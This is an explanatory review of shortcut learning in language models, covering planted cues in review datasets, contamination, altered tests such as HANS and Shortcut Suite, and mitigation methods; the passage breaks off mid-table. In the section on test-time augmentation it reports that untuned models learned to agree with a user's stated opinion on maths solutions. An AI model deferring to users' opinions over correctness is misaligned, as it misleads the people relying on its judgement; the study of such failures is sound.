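# Shortcut learning in large language models: what altered tests show about benchmark accuracy

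## What a shortcut is and how altered tests reveal it

Shortcut learning is a failing in which a machine-learning model gives right answers on a test by relying on something that merely happens to accompany them. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with beer reviews. Suppose that in one collection, casual writers tend to give high ratings, while professional critics, who write formally, tend to give low ones. A model trained on these reviews can predict ratings well by checking how formal the language is. But when a critic praises a beer in formal prose, the model marks the review as negative.

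Researchers score and compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of those questions that a model gets right; with two possible answers, blind guessing gives about 50%. Researchers usually split one collection of examples at random, train the model on most of it (the training data) and test it on the rest, so the test items are new to the model but come from the same source. A cue is a feature of the text, such as a word, a style or a topic, that goes with a particular answer. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a cue, such as labeling a text negative because its style is formal. It works on the usual test but fails when the cue no longer goes with the right answer.

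That usage follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, including real-world use. Its smallest example is a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, location and the number of white pixels), so no test with the same layout could have shown which one the network was using.

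Shortcut learning is traditionally compared to Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), reported that the horse was right 89% of the time when it could see the questioner and 6% of the time when blinders blocked its view. Questioners unintentionally jerked their heads slightly upward when the count reached the right number, and the horse stopped tapping when it saw this movement.

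Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its performance well enough, a rule of caution they borrow from the study of animals. They consider a score on a dataset poor evidence of such an ability, but they do not deny that networks can have one.

### Why training produces shortcuts

Training gradually adjusts a model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the known answers. It does not distinguish features that make an answer right from those that often occur alongside them. If formality predicts the rating, greater sensitivity to formality lowers the error, so training keeps that sensitivity. According to Geirhos and colleagues, cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, makes this worse because it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor that suffices.

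A shortcut learned in training also works on a test drawn from the same source. Du, He and colleagues (2022) state this condition formally in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*: texts and labels have the same joint probability distribution in training and testing. When this holds, a model that judges the prose can score as well as one that judges the beer. In the work they review, BERT, a Google language model from 2018, lost more than 20% of its accuracy on language tasks when the test data followed a different distribution.

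Training can settle on a review's style even though its content should predict the rating better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by separating a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). The study used artificial datasets with two features per example. The intended feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the other matched it less often but was amplified in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied on the less predictive feature, for instance when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong. This bias was greater in deeper networks and small in purely linear models. An image network shown coloured shapes likewise favoured a larger shape over a smaller one that predicted the label better. *Shortcut Features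 as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found the same combination of lower predictivity and higher availability in real-world data.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the preference into a cost calculation. They model training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a decision rule and N training examples, the expected cost, leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, is

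L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to write down the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut (s) is cheap to write down and predicts somewhat worse; the intended rule (r) is the reverse. Comparing the two totals, the intended rule becomes the cheaper one only when

N > (L(r) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(r)).

More data therefore helps, but the amount needed depends on the denominator. If the cue fits nearly every training example, the shortcut predicts the labels almost as well as the intended rule, so the denominator approaches zero and the required amount of data becomes enormous. More varied data, in which the cue fails more often, lowers the threshold. This is consistent with what Geirhos and colleagues observed, that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear just because a dataset grows. Marty and colleagues also warn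 that with very large amounts of data, training can move past the intended rule to a complicated cue that predicts the training labels even better but fails elsewhere. They tested the theory on coloured images of handwritten digits, so applying it to language models is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

A cue that strongly predicts a label does not always become a shortcut, because a model trained on the data may not use it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a first sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open a second. In one large NLI collection, for example, the word "never" raises the odds of the label "contradiction" by a factor of 2.86. They had a language model make minimal edits to examples, removing a suspected pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and a second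 language model checked the edits. They then measured whether the trained classifier became less confident in the label associated with the pattern. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT trained on the same NLI data, depended on six.

Agents that learn by trial and error are similarly selective. *Spurious Tool Use (2026)* planted a search-related marker in factual questions during training, and the agent then made many needless searches on maths problems that carried the marker. Planting code-related markers in maths problems had almost no corresponding effect on factual questions, although the training data had the same imbalance.

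The beer example assumes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. In prompting, the user instead describes the task in words, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model gets no further training. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports shortcuts in prompting too, and groups them by origin. Some come from the model's earlier training. GPT-4, for instance, decoded at least half of the messages whose letters had been shifted by 1, 3 or 13 places, the most common shifts, but under 3% at any other shift. Others come from the prompt. For example, if the worked examples that mention cities are all labeled negative, a model may label a new sentence about a different city negative.

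The two surveys differ on whether size helps. Du and colleagues report that larger fine-tuned models generalise better than smaller ones of the same design, while Song and colleagues report that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts when prompted. One explanation they cite is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including misleading ones. Both surveys cover models that are now old.

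### Shortcuts and contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Like a shortcut, it inflates scores, and a score alone doesn't show which of the two is responsible. Suppose two models each get 90% on a set of yes-or-no questions, one because it has memorized the questions and their answers, the other because it relies on a cue. On new questions written the same way, the model that memorized the answers falls to about 50% if it can only guess, while the model that relies on the cue stays near 90%. The second model's score falls only when the cue no longer predicts the answer.

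In practice, the training data may contain an exact copy of a test item, a paraphrase, the document behind it or an online discussion of the benchmark. *Excess Separability (2026)* notes that each inflates scores by a different mechanism. A model can also have memorised an item without this changing its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning (2026)* adds the case of a model that has seen a benchmark's training examples but none of its test questions. A model that has seen ten thousand school maths problems of one type may need only pattern completion to solve the next, while a model that has seen three would have to work it out.

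In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on items with the same content as test items but different wording. Accuracy on held-out items from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments, and by 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of contamination. Most of the gain did not carry over to related benchmarks. The effect falls between memorisation and a general improvement in ability, because memorised answers cannot explain a gain on held-out items and a general improvement should have carried over further.

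*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates shortcuts from memorisation. The researchers generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder, a program that composes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from templates. Using new questions should rule out memorised answers. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, still reached 87% accuracy after training on surface features of such questions, roughly the level of current language models. Many of the questions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease.

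The language models' behaviour was consistent with this. Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, which formal causal reasoning needs to settle the answer. Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers instead deleted key probabilities, making the calculation impossible, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a separate benchmark with similar questions, the frontier models scored 48.6% to 52.2%.

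Models may still have learned the shortcut through contamination. CLadder questions have been public since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues think models probably learned the generator's patterns from them, though nobody can check this without the training data. They did show that the patterns are easy to learn. Four open models that initially scored between 52% and 64% all passed 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. Another of their results fits this explanation less well. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so some surface patterns hold across both benchmarks, and the frontier models were evidently not using those.

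### Three ways to alter a test

New questions from the same source leave a shortcut intact, so researchers change the questions themselves. An altered test is a version of a benchmark in which a suspected cue misleads, disappears or suffers some disturbance. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the usual test minus accuracy on the altered one, in percentage points. There are three main ways to make the change:

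- Reverse the cue. In an anti-test set of beer reviews, the formal reviews are now the favourable ones.
- Remove the cue. In a neutral test, all the reviews are equally formal, or formality carries no information about the rating.
- Disturb the text and keep the answer. A sum about apples gains a sentence about the weather, and the total stays the same.

Reversing the cue is the harshest test, because a model that follows the cue is pushed towards wrong answers and can score below chance. A neutral test shows what the model can do without the cue. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two small models to tell positive from negative film-review sentences, after putting negative training sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Llama 3.2 1B scored 93.2% on clean sentences when trained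 without the cue. When 99% of the training examples carried the cue, it scored 49.0% on clean sentences, no better than guessing, but was almost perfect on sentences that still had the cue, a gap of about 51 points.

The size of the drop varied across models, cues and training runs. Gemma 3 1B kept 60.2% under the same treatment, and 84.2% when the cue was a speaker label at the start of the sentence. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could read that label easily, so a model can represent a cue without relying on it much. In separate runs with 10,000 training examples, Llama kept 69.6% on clean sentences with the capital-letters cue still at 99%. Singh used a single random seed throughout, so the exact figures are uncertain.

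Making small changes to the text is useful when nobody knows in advance what the cue is. Clarke and colleagues deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from CLadder questions and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. For one question that the model always got right, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero. This is a striking case from a handful of examples, and different tokens mattered for other questions.

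All three methods depend on the altered question still having a clear right answer. If an edit makes a question ambiguous or harder, accuracy can fall with no shortcut involved, which is why Ravuru and Srivastava had a second model check every edit. Other experiments delete the material a solver needs, for example by showing NLI models only the second sentence. In those experiments, a high score reveals a shortcut.

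### Two senses of "concept" and of "authorship"

Zhou and colleagues use "concept" to mean a subject that a text discusses. In a beer review rated for mouthfeel, for example, aroma is a separate concept, and a model can use it as a cue if it comes up mostly in favourable reviews. In research on understanding, a concept is something the model is supposed to grasp. A model may define a sonnet correctly but fail to recognise one, even if the test contains no misleading cue.

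Whether an author's style is a shortcut also depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite reviews in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway so that style correlated with the rating, which let a model use style as a shortcut. In authorship attribution, the task of identifying a text's author from the text alone, style is legitimate evidence. The likely shortcut there is topic. If only one author in the training data writes about gardening, a model can name that author from the word "compost".

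## Reviews in which a word, a style or a topic predicts the rating

The formal and casual beer reviews come from a larger experiment in 2024, in which Zhou and colleagues planted seven cues in collections of reviews and comments and fine-tuned language models on the results. They tested each model twice, first with the cue still pointing to the right label and then with the link reversed. The models were BERT, which has 0.11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), two versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. All of these models are now old, so the scores describe only that generation.

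The cues fall into three classes. An occurrence cue is a particular word, any of a group of synonyms, or any word from a category such as country names. A style cue is the register (formal or casual) or the writing style of a particular author. A concept cue is the presence of a second subject in the review, or the opinion expressed about that subject.

Zhou and colleagues planted the occurrence and style cues in Yelp reviews, rated from one to five stars, and in Go Emotions, a set of Reddit comments. They kept four of the Go Emotions labels, which in rising order of intensity are neutral, amusement, joy and excitement. They planted the concept cues in beer reviews, where the model has to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) on a four-step scale.

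### Planting a word and reversing it

The simplest cue was the word "honestly". Zhou and colleagues first deleted it from every Yelp review. They then put it back at the start of a randomly chosen sentence, with a probability that depended on the rating:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and normal test | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Anti-test set | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

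A strength parameter, λ, multiplies the probabilities in the training data. At λ = 0.8, a five-star training review gets the word 80% of the time and a two-star review 20% of the time. The researchers trained models at λ = 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and always tested them at full strength (λ = 1). For Go Emotions, which has four labels, the probabilities were 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100%.

Suppose a Yelp test has 100 reviews at each rating from one to five stars. In the normal test, 250 reviews contain "honestly", and the largest group of these is the 100 five-star reviews. The largest group of the other 250 is the 100 one-star reviews. The best rule based only on the word is therefore to predict five stars when it is present and one star when it is absent. This gets 200 of the 500 reviews right, or 40%. In the anti-test set, every one-star review contains the word and no five-star review does, so the same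 rule gets every review wrong. Random guessing would get 20% right on either test.

BERT, trained at λ = 1, scored 63.4% on the normal test and 36.4% on the anti-test set, averaged over five runs. The 27-point drop shows that it relied on a word that has nothing to do with the rating. It also used the content of the reviews, since the first score is well above the 40% limit and the second is well above zero.

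The appendix also gives BERT's score on unmodified reviews, which was 54.0%. The helpful word therefore seems to have added about 9 points and the misleading word to have removed about 18. These estimates are rough, because the absence of "honestly" is also a cue. At λ = 1, every five-star training review contained the word, so a model can learn that its absence rules out five stars. When BERT was trained at λ = 0.6, where 40% of five-star reviews lacked the word, its score on unmodified reviews rose to 61.0%.

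Zhou and colleagues also measured how much each word contributed to the predictions on 100 test reviews, using SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the words of its input. For BERT trained at λ = 1, "honestly" contributed an average of 1.58 towards five stars and −0.85 towards one star. The average for other words was close to zero, though positive and negative words cancel out in that average. At λ = 0.8, "honestly" contributed only 0.53 towards five stars.

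BERT's drop in accuracy also shrank as λ went from 1 to 0.8 to 0.6. It fell from 27.0 points to 8.5 and then 2.8 on Yelp, and from 71.2 points to 30.8 and then 5.5 on Go Emotions. A modest number of exceptions in the training data therefore removed most of the effect, probably because the top label no longer always came with the word.

The other occurrence cues are less literal. For the synonym cue, the researchers drew at random from 15 phrases such as "to be honest" and "frankly speaking". For the category cue, they opened each text with "I wrote this review in" and the name of a country or city, and countries became more common as the rating rose. The test sets used place names that were not in the training set, so memorizing names could not help. BERT's score on Yelp still fell from 65.0% to 38.1%, so it had learned to tell countries from cities well enough to apply the link to ratings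 to new names.

### Shakespeare, Hemingway and the smell of beer

No existing collection had the style cues that Zhou and colleagues wanted, so they used Llama 2 70B, a larger relative of the models under test, to rewrite the texts. To vary register, they had it write a formal and a casual version. To vary author, they prompted it to rewrite the text as if William Shakespeare or Ernest Hemingway had written it. They then chose between the two versions using the same kind of schedule as for "honestly". In the Go Emotions training data at λ = 1, every excited comment was in Shakespeare's style and every neutral one was in Hemingway's. The anti-test set swapped the two styles.

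The concept cues, in which the presence of a subject predicts the rating, needed no rewriting. The researchers joined each palate review to a second review, about either the beer's aroma or its appearance. The higher the palate rating, the more likely the second review was to be about aroma. They picked the second review without regard to its own rating, so only its subject helped predict the palate rating.

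For the correlation cue, the second review was always about aroma, and its rating matched the palate rating. For example, a beer with a wonderful mouthfeel also had a wonderful smell. In the anti-test set, the two ratings always differed by two points on the four-point scale, so the highest palate rating came with the second-lowest aroma rating.

The table gives accuracy on the normal test and then on the anti-test set, for models trained at λ = 1.

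| Cue | Collection | BERT | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | Yelp | 63.4% → 36.4% | 72.6% → 67.0% |
| Synonyms | Yelp | 63.5% → 44.8% | 70.2% → 69.1% |
| Country or city | Yelp | 65.0% → 38.1% | 71.3% → 69.2% |
| Register | Yelp | 60.8% → 41.5% | 69.5% → 61.0% |
| Author | Yelp | 60.4% → 33.3% | 65.5% → 55.6% |
| "Honestly" | Go Emotions | 91.4% → 20.3% | 83.9% → 49.3% |
| Synonyms | Go Emotions | 91.0% → 50.2% | 88.1% → 61.1% |
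| Country or city | Go Emotions | 91.5% → 33.7% | 88.1% → 87.3% |
| Register | Go Emotions | 89.1% → 30.2% | 88.4% → 45.2% |
| Author | Go Emotions | 73.7% → 18.7% | 74.8% → 17.6% |
| Subject present | Beer | 78.8% → 66.4% | 78.9% → 77.0% |
| Matching opinion | Beer | 91.2% → 69.5% | 77.9% → 50.1% |

The author-style shortcut on Go Emotions lowered the scores of both BERT and Llama 3 8B to below the 25% that random guessing among four labels would give. Llama 3 8B did no better than BERT, although it has more than 70 times as many parameters.

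Zhou and colleagues mostly report the Llama results as macro F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that are right) and recall (the share of the texts deserving the label that receive it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, is the unweighted average of each label's F1 score, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Llama 3 8B's macro F1 on author style fell from 0.569 to 0.202.

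Accuracy and macro F1 sometimes give different results. They should be close on Yelp, where every rating is equally common, but Llama 3 8B's drop for register is about 0.09 in accuracy and 0.251 in macro F1. A few outputs outside the five ratings could cause this gap if the scoring program treated each as an extra label with an F1 of zero. Accuracy therefore looks more reliable for the Llama models.

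Changing the subject of the second beer review lowered scores far less. BERT lost 12.4 points, and each of the three Llama models lost about 2 points or less. The models made little use of the subject, even though it was a fairly strong predictor of the rating. If the four ratings were equally common, a rule that used only the subject would score 50% on the normal test and 0% on the anti-test set.

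Zhou and colleagues tested topics and styles on different collections, so their results don't show that topics mislead models less than styles do. The collection makes a large difference, since the same word, "honestly", lowered BERT's score by 71 points on Go Emotions and by 27 on Yelp. One difference is that BERT had 1,619 training comments from Go Emotions and 9,500 training reviews from Yelp. The compression theory of Marty and colleagues predicts that models rely more on shortcuts when training data is scarce.

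### Size and unstable runs

The Llama models usually lost fewer points than BERT, but they did not improve steadily from one model to the next. When the aroma opinion became misleading, Llama 2 7B lost 2.4 points and Llama 3 8B lost 27.8. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better training helps a model pick up subtle features, including misleading ones. This is possible, but the results varied a lot between training runs. The reported variance of the 27.8-point drop corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 points.

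Llama 2 13B was even less stable. Its drop for "honestly" on Go Emotions averaged 20.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 25. On Yelp, its accuracy with the same cue supposedly fell from 72.7% to 16.9%, by far the largest drop of any Llama model on that collection. The appendix shows a division-by-zero error in place of the variance of this drop. Spreadsheets return that error for the variance of a single value, so the Yelp result probably comes from one run.

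Another reason to discard this result is that the two accuracy figures almost certainly do not come from one model tested on the same reviews. Half of the reviews in the normal test do not contain "honestly" and should be the same in the unmodified test. Even if the model got every review with the word right, it would need correct answers on reviews without the word, amounting to at least 22.7% of the whole test, to score 72.7%. It should therefore score at least 22.7% on the unmodified test, but the appendix gives 17.6%. At λ = 0.8, the drop was only 4 points.

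### Planted cues and rewritten texts

In the author-style tests, the rewriting may have changed the right answers. Zhou and colleagues instructed Llama 2 70B to keep the original meaning in the formal and casual versions, but gave no such instruction for the Shakespeare and Hemingway versions. A GPT-4 model rated how similar the attitudes in the rewritten texts were to those in the originals. The Shakespeare versions averaged 4.12 on Yelp and 4.20 on Go Emotions, on a scale where 4 means 75% similar and 5 means fully similar. Zhou and colleagues accept that the labels of some middling reviews may have shifted, but argue that this would not affect their conclusions.

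That is convincing for the general conclusion, since "honestly" and the place names caused large drops without any rewriting, but less convincing for the size of the author-style drop. In the researchers' example, the Shakespearean version of a beer review begins with "Hark!" Rewriting a neutral comment this way may make it sound excited, while a terse imitation of Hemingway can make a joyful one sound less excited. The anti-test set consists of these combinations, so some of the "wrong" answers may be reasonable readings of the new text.

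Two other results fit this suspicion. Llama 3 8B scored 84.0% on the unmodified comments, 9 points more than on the normal test, even though it could use the style cue on the normal test. And when the researchers weakened the cues to λ = 0.6, BERT's drops on Go Emotions shrank to between 3 and 6 points for the three occurrence cues, but the drop for author style was still 18.6 points. Style could also be a cue that models pick up unusually easily, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

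A more basic limit is that the researchers planted every cue and made it very strong, so the results show what models can learn from a faulty collection but not how faulty ordinary collections are. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for word cues in two standard collections of film reviews with no planted cues. They found 13 word patterns that strongly predicted the label and occurred often enough to test, and BERT depended on none of them. Removing a pattern while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's confidence by less than one percentage point on average. The patterns were sentiment words, which predict the label because they express what the task measures. Ravuru and Srivastava's method works only on patterns that a line of code can detect, so it would miss a style or a topic.

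Evidence on natural styles and topics comes from a different task, detecting misinformation. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 14 existing collections and two new ones built from question-and-answer data. It left the texts unchanged but selected items so that a natural feature went with false items in training and true items in the test. When the feature was a subjective or neutral style, the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, was lower than with a random selection of the same size on 8 collections, higher on 3 and the same on 5. When the feature was topic, accuracy was lower on 12, higher on 2 and the same on 2. Natural cues can therefore mislead a trained model, though much less dependably than planted ones.

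Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 8B rewrite the texts in a formal or informal tone. BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1% in ordinary testing to 8.8% when the link between tone and the correct label was reversed. Two models that were prompted without any training on the collections barely changed, with Llama 3 going from 58.8% to 56.4% and a Mistral model from 53.9% to 54.3%. They had not been trained on the planted link, so they had not learned to use it. They were also much less accurate than BERT in ordinary testing.

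### Training methods that resist shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to keep a model from relying on misleading cues. A2R and CR (causal rationalization) both make the model select the parts of a text that justify the label and predict from those parts. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) fine-tunes BERT until it overfits, then retrains only the last layer, giving more weight to under-represented kinds of examples.

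A2R almost eliminated the effect of the place names, with a drop of 0.4 points on Yelp and 0.9 on Go Emotions. Zhou and colleagues think this is because A2R selects whole sentences and can leave out the one containing the place name. A2R failed on author style, which is present in every sentence. Its accuracy fell from 48.7% to 16.1% on Yelp and from 59.6% to 7.7% on Go Emotions. It was also less accurate than BERT on the normal Yelp test with "honestly", at 53.3% against 63.4%.

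CR's macro F1 dropped less than BERT's in 11 of the 12 combinations of cue and dataset, A2R's in 9 and AFR's in 8. AFR did little to reduce reliance on the word "honestly" in Go Emotions, where its score fell from 90.2% to 20.8%. This may be partly due to the test's design. At λ = 1 the training data contains no excited comments without the word and no neutral comments with it, so AFR had no such examples to give extra weight to.

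Two of the same researchers, Zhou and Zhu (2024), soon proposed their own method in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*. It selects features by counterfactual reasoning and reweights the training examples. They report that it performs best among methods that do not require labels showing which examples contain the cue.

Another approach, invariant risk minimization, keeps the sources of training data separate, whereas ordinary training pools them and reduces the average error. It adds a penalty when the classifier that suits one source does not suit another. The penalty discourages the classifier from using a cue that is perfectly reliable in one source but less reliable in another, and leaves it free to use the content, which predicts the label equally well in both.

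Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this with actors' names in film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, always in one source and 85% of the time in the other. After ordinary training, a classifier scored 75.9% on clean reviews, 87.0% when the name matched the label and 57.4% when it contradicted the label. With a strong penalty, the scores were 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%. The method removed most of the name's effect but lowered accuracy on clean reviews by about 4 points. The average slightly overstates the method's success, because effects in the positive and negative reviews partly cancelled out.

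The method needs sources in which the strength of the cue differs, because otherwise there is nothing to penalize and the method reduces to ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a frozen, compact version of BERT, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to a fully fine-tuned language model.

### Removing a known shortcut at test time

All these methods require retraining, which is impossible for someone who can only send text to a finished model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, published a way round this in October 2026. It works for a shortcut that the user already knows about. An editor, which can be a simple program or another language model, makes one version of the test text for each possible value of the cue and leaves everything else alone.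 The original model labels every version, and the method takes a weighted average of its answers:

prediction = Σ w(s) × M(text with the cue set to s)

Here M is the probability that the model gives to a label, s runs over the values of the cue, and the weights w(s) add up to 1.

One of their two tasks was to tell attorneys from paralegals using biographies. In training, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. If a biography's content alone makes "paralegal" 80% likely, the odds are 4 to 1. A model that has fully learned the gender pattern multiplies those odds by 19 (95/5) for a woman and divides them by 19 for a man. It then gives "paralegal" a probability of 99% for the woman and 17% for the man, so a male paralegal gets the wrong label. If the method averages the predictions for the male and female versions with equal weight, the probability is 58%, and he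 gets the right label.

Matton and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that equal weights cannot change how the method ranks texts, but equal weights make the probabilities inaccurate (58% instead of 80%). The ideal weight for each version is the probability of that gender given the rest of the biography. In the example, the weights are 77% for a woman and 23% for a man, which gives 0.77 × 99% + 0.23 × 17% ≈ 80%. A user without the training data cannot calculate these weights directly. The method can estimate them from the probability that the language model assigns to each version's text, if the model learned to predict both the texts and the labels and if the edits are equally fluent. A selection procedure runs three checks on unlabeled test texts and uses equal weights if any check fails.

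The researchers fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a strong cue, then tested them with the cue reversed. When the models learned to predict both texts and labels, average accuracy on the occupations was 29.2% without the method and 84.8% with it. Models trained on balanced data, where gender carried no information, reached 85.5%.

The other task was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the cue was a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". The method raised accuracy from 5.9% to 59.7%, slightly above the 57.1% of models trained on balanced data. But when the models had learned to predict only the label, it raised accuracy from 6.4% to 52.1%, while balanced training gave 71.5%. Although averaging can cancel a cue, it cannot teach models a skill they failed to learn because the cue made that skill unnecessary.

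Models with no fine-tuning had a similar weakness on the maths task. They scored 27.8% when the user's stated opinion was usually wrong, and the method raised this to 56.5%. These models must have learned to agree with the user in their earlier training, so although the prompted misinformation detectors were steady, models without fine-tuning can still be affected by other cues.

The method makes models perform worse when the cue is still reliable. Matton and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance. On maths tests that kept the training pattern, AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.725 for the models that had learned both texts and labels. On the occupations, it fell from 0.988 to 0.921.

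The user must also know the cue and all its values, and must be able to change the cue without changing anything else in the text. This would be easy for "honestly", since a program can insert or delete a word. To neutralize an author's style, another model would have to rewrite every text in each style, and the rewriting could again change the emotion that the first model is supposed to identify.

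## Natural language inference with words or whole sentences removed

Researchers planted most of the cues in the review experiments. In natural language inference (NLI), the people who wrote the test items introduced cues by accident. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules it out and "neutral" if it leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example of each for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock":

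| Label | Hypothesis (paraphrased) |
|---|---|
| Entailment | At least three people are on the dock. |
| Neutral | She is selling the sticks to support her family. |
| Contradiction | She is not accepting money for the sticks. |

These items come from SNLI, a collection of more than 500,000 pairs. For each photo caption, paid online workers wrote one hypothesis to fit each label. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, collected the same way but with premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English.

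### Guessing the label without the premise

The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should have little information for predicting it. Always giving the most common label scores about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only neural network on ten NLI datasets, and it did better than always giving the most common label on six of them.

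The classifiers were picking up the workers' habits. A quick way to contradict a caption is to add "not" or "nobody", or to say that the people in it are sleeping. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose, and entailed ones often replace a specific word with a general one. The SNLI instructions probably encouraged these habits. Their sample caption describes two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis mentions "animals outdoors", and the neutral one adds "to catch a stick".

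Models that see both sentences also do better when these cues are present. Gururangan and colleagues labeled SNLI test items easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got them right and hard if it got them wrong. The best of three standard NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its score on the hard items is still far above chance, so the model was using the premise too. In a similar test for multiple-choice exams, models choose among the options without seeing the question.

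Deleting the easy items does not solve the problem. Removing all the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word in neutral and entailed items, where it becomes a cue for those labels instead.

### Word overlap and HANS

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect cues that involve both sentences, such as word overlap. When every word of an MNLI hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is usually "entailment". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 such pairs in the training data with that label and 261 without it.

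HANS is a test built from sentence templates. In half of its 30,000 items, the overlap rule, which assumes that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS also tests two narrower rules. Under the subsequence rule, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent rule, a premise entails any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept".

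BERT scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. On HANS, where chance is 50%, it scored 95% to 99% when the word-overlap rules gave the right answer and 4% to 16% when they gave the wrong one. HANS sentences are also harder than MNLI's for people, and online workers averaged 76% on them. But the workers did about equally well on both kinds of item, so the overlap rules don't explain their mistakes.

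Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT's score to almost 100%. McCoy and colleagues then left some sentence types out of the added examples, and the improvement did not always carry over to the omitted types. In one run, none of the passive sentences in the added examples entailed the hypothesis. BERT then misclassified every passive sentence that did entail the hypothesis, probably because it had learned a new shortcut.

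Singh made the overlap cue stronger instead. When 99% of the training pairs fit the cue, Llama 3.2 1B scored 95.8% on pairs that fit it and 81.1% on a balanced test. This gap of about 15 points is much smaller than the 51-point gap for capital letters in film reviews.

### Shortcut Suite

The models in these early experiments had all received training on NLI data. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested models that only received instructions. Their collection, Shortcut Suite, covers six cues. Three are the HANS rules. The other three tests change 3,000 ordinary MNLI items without, in principle, changing the answer:

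- The negation test adds a true but irrelevant statement to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red".
- The position test adds phrases such as "and red is red" five times at different places in the item.
- The style test rewrites the premise in the English of the Bible.

The table gives the accuracy of four of the eight models in the main comparison. For the HANS rules, it includes only items where the rule gives the wrong answer.

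| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 85.6% | 76.2% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
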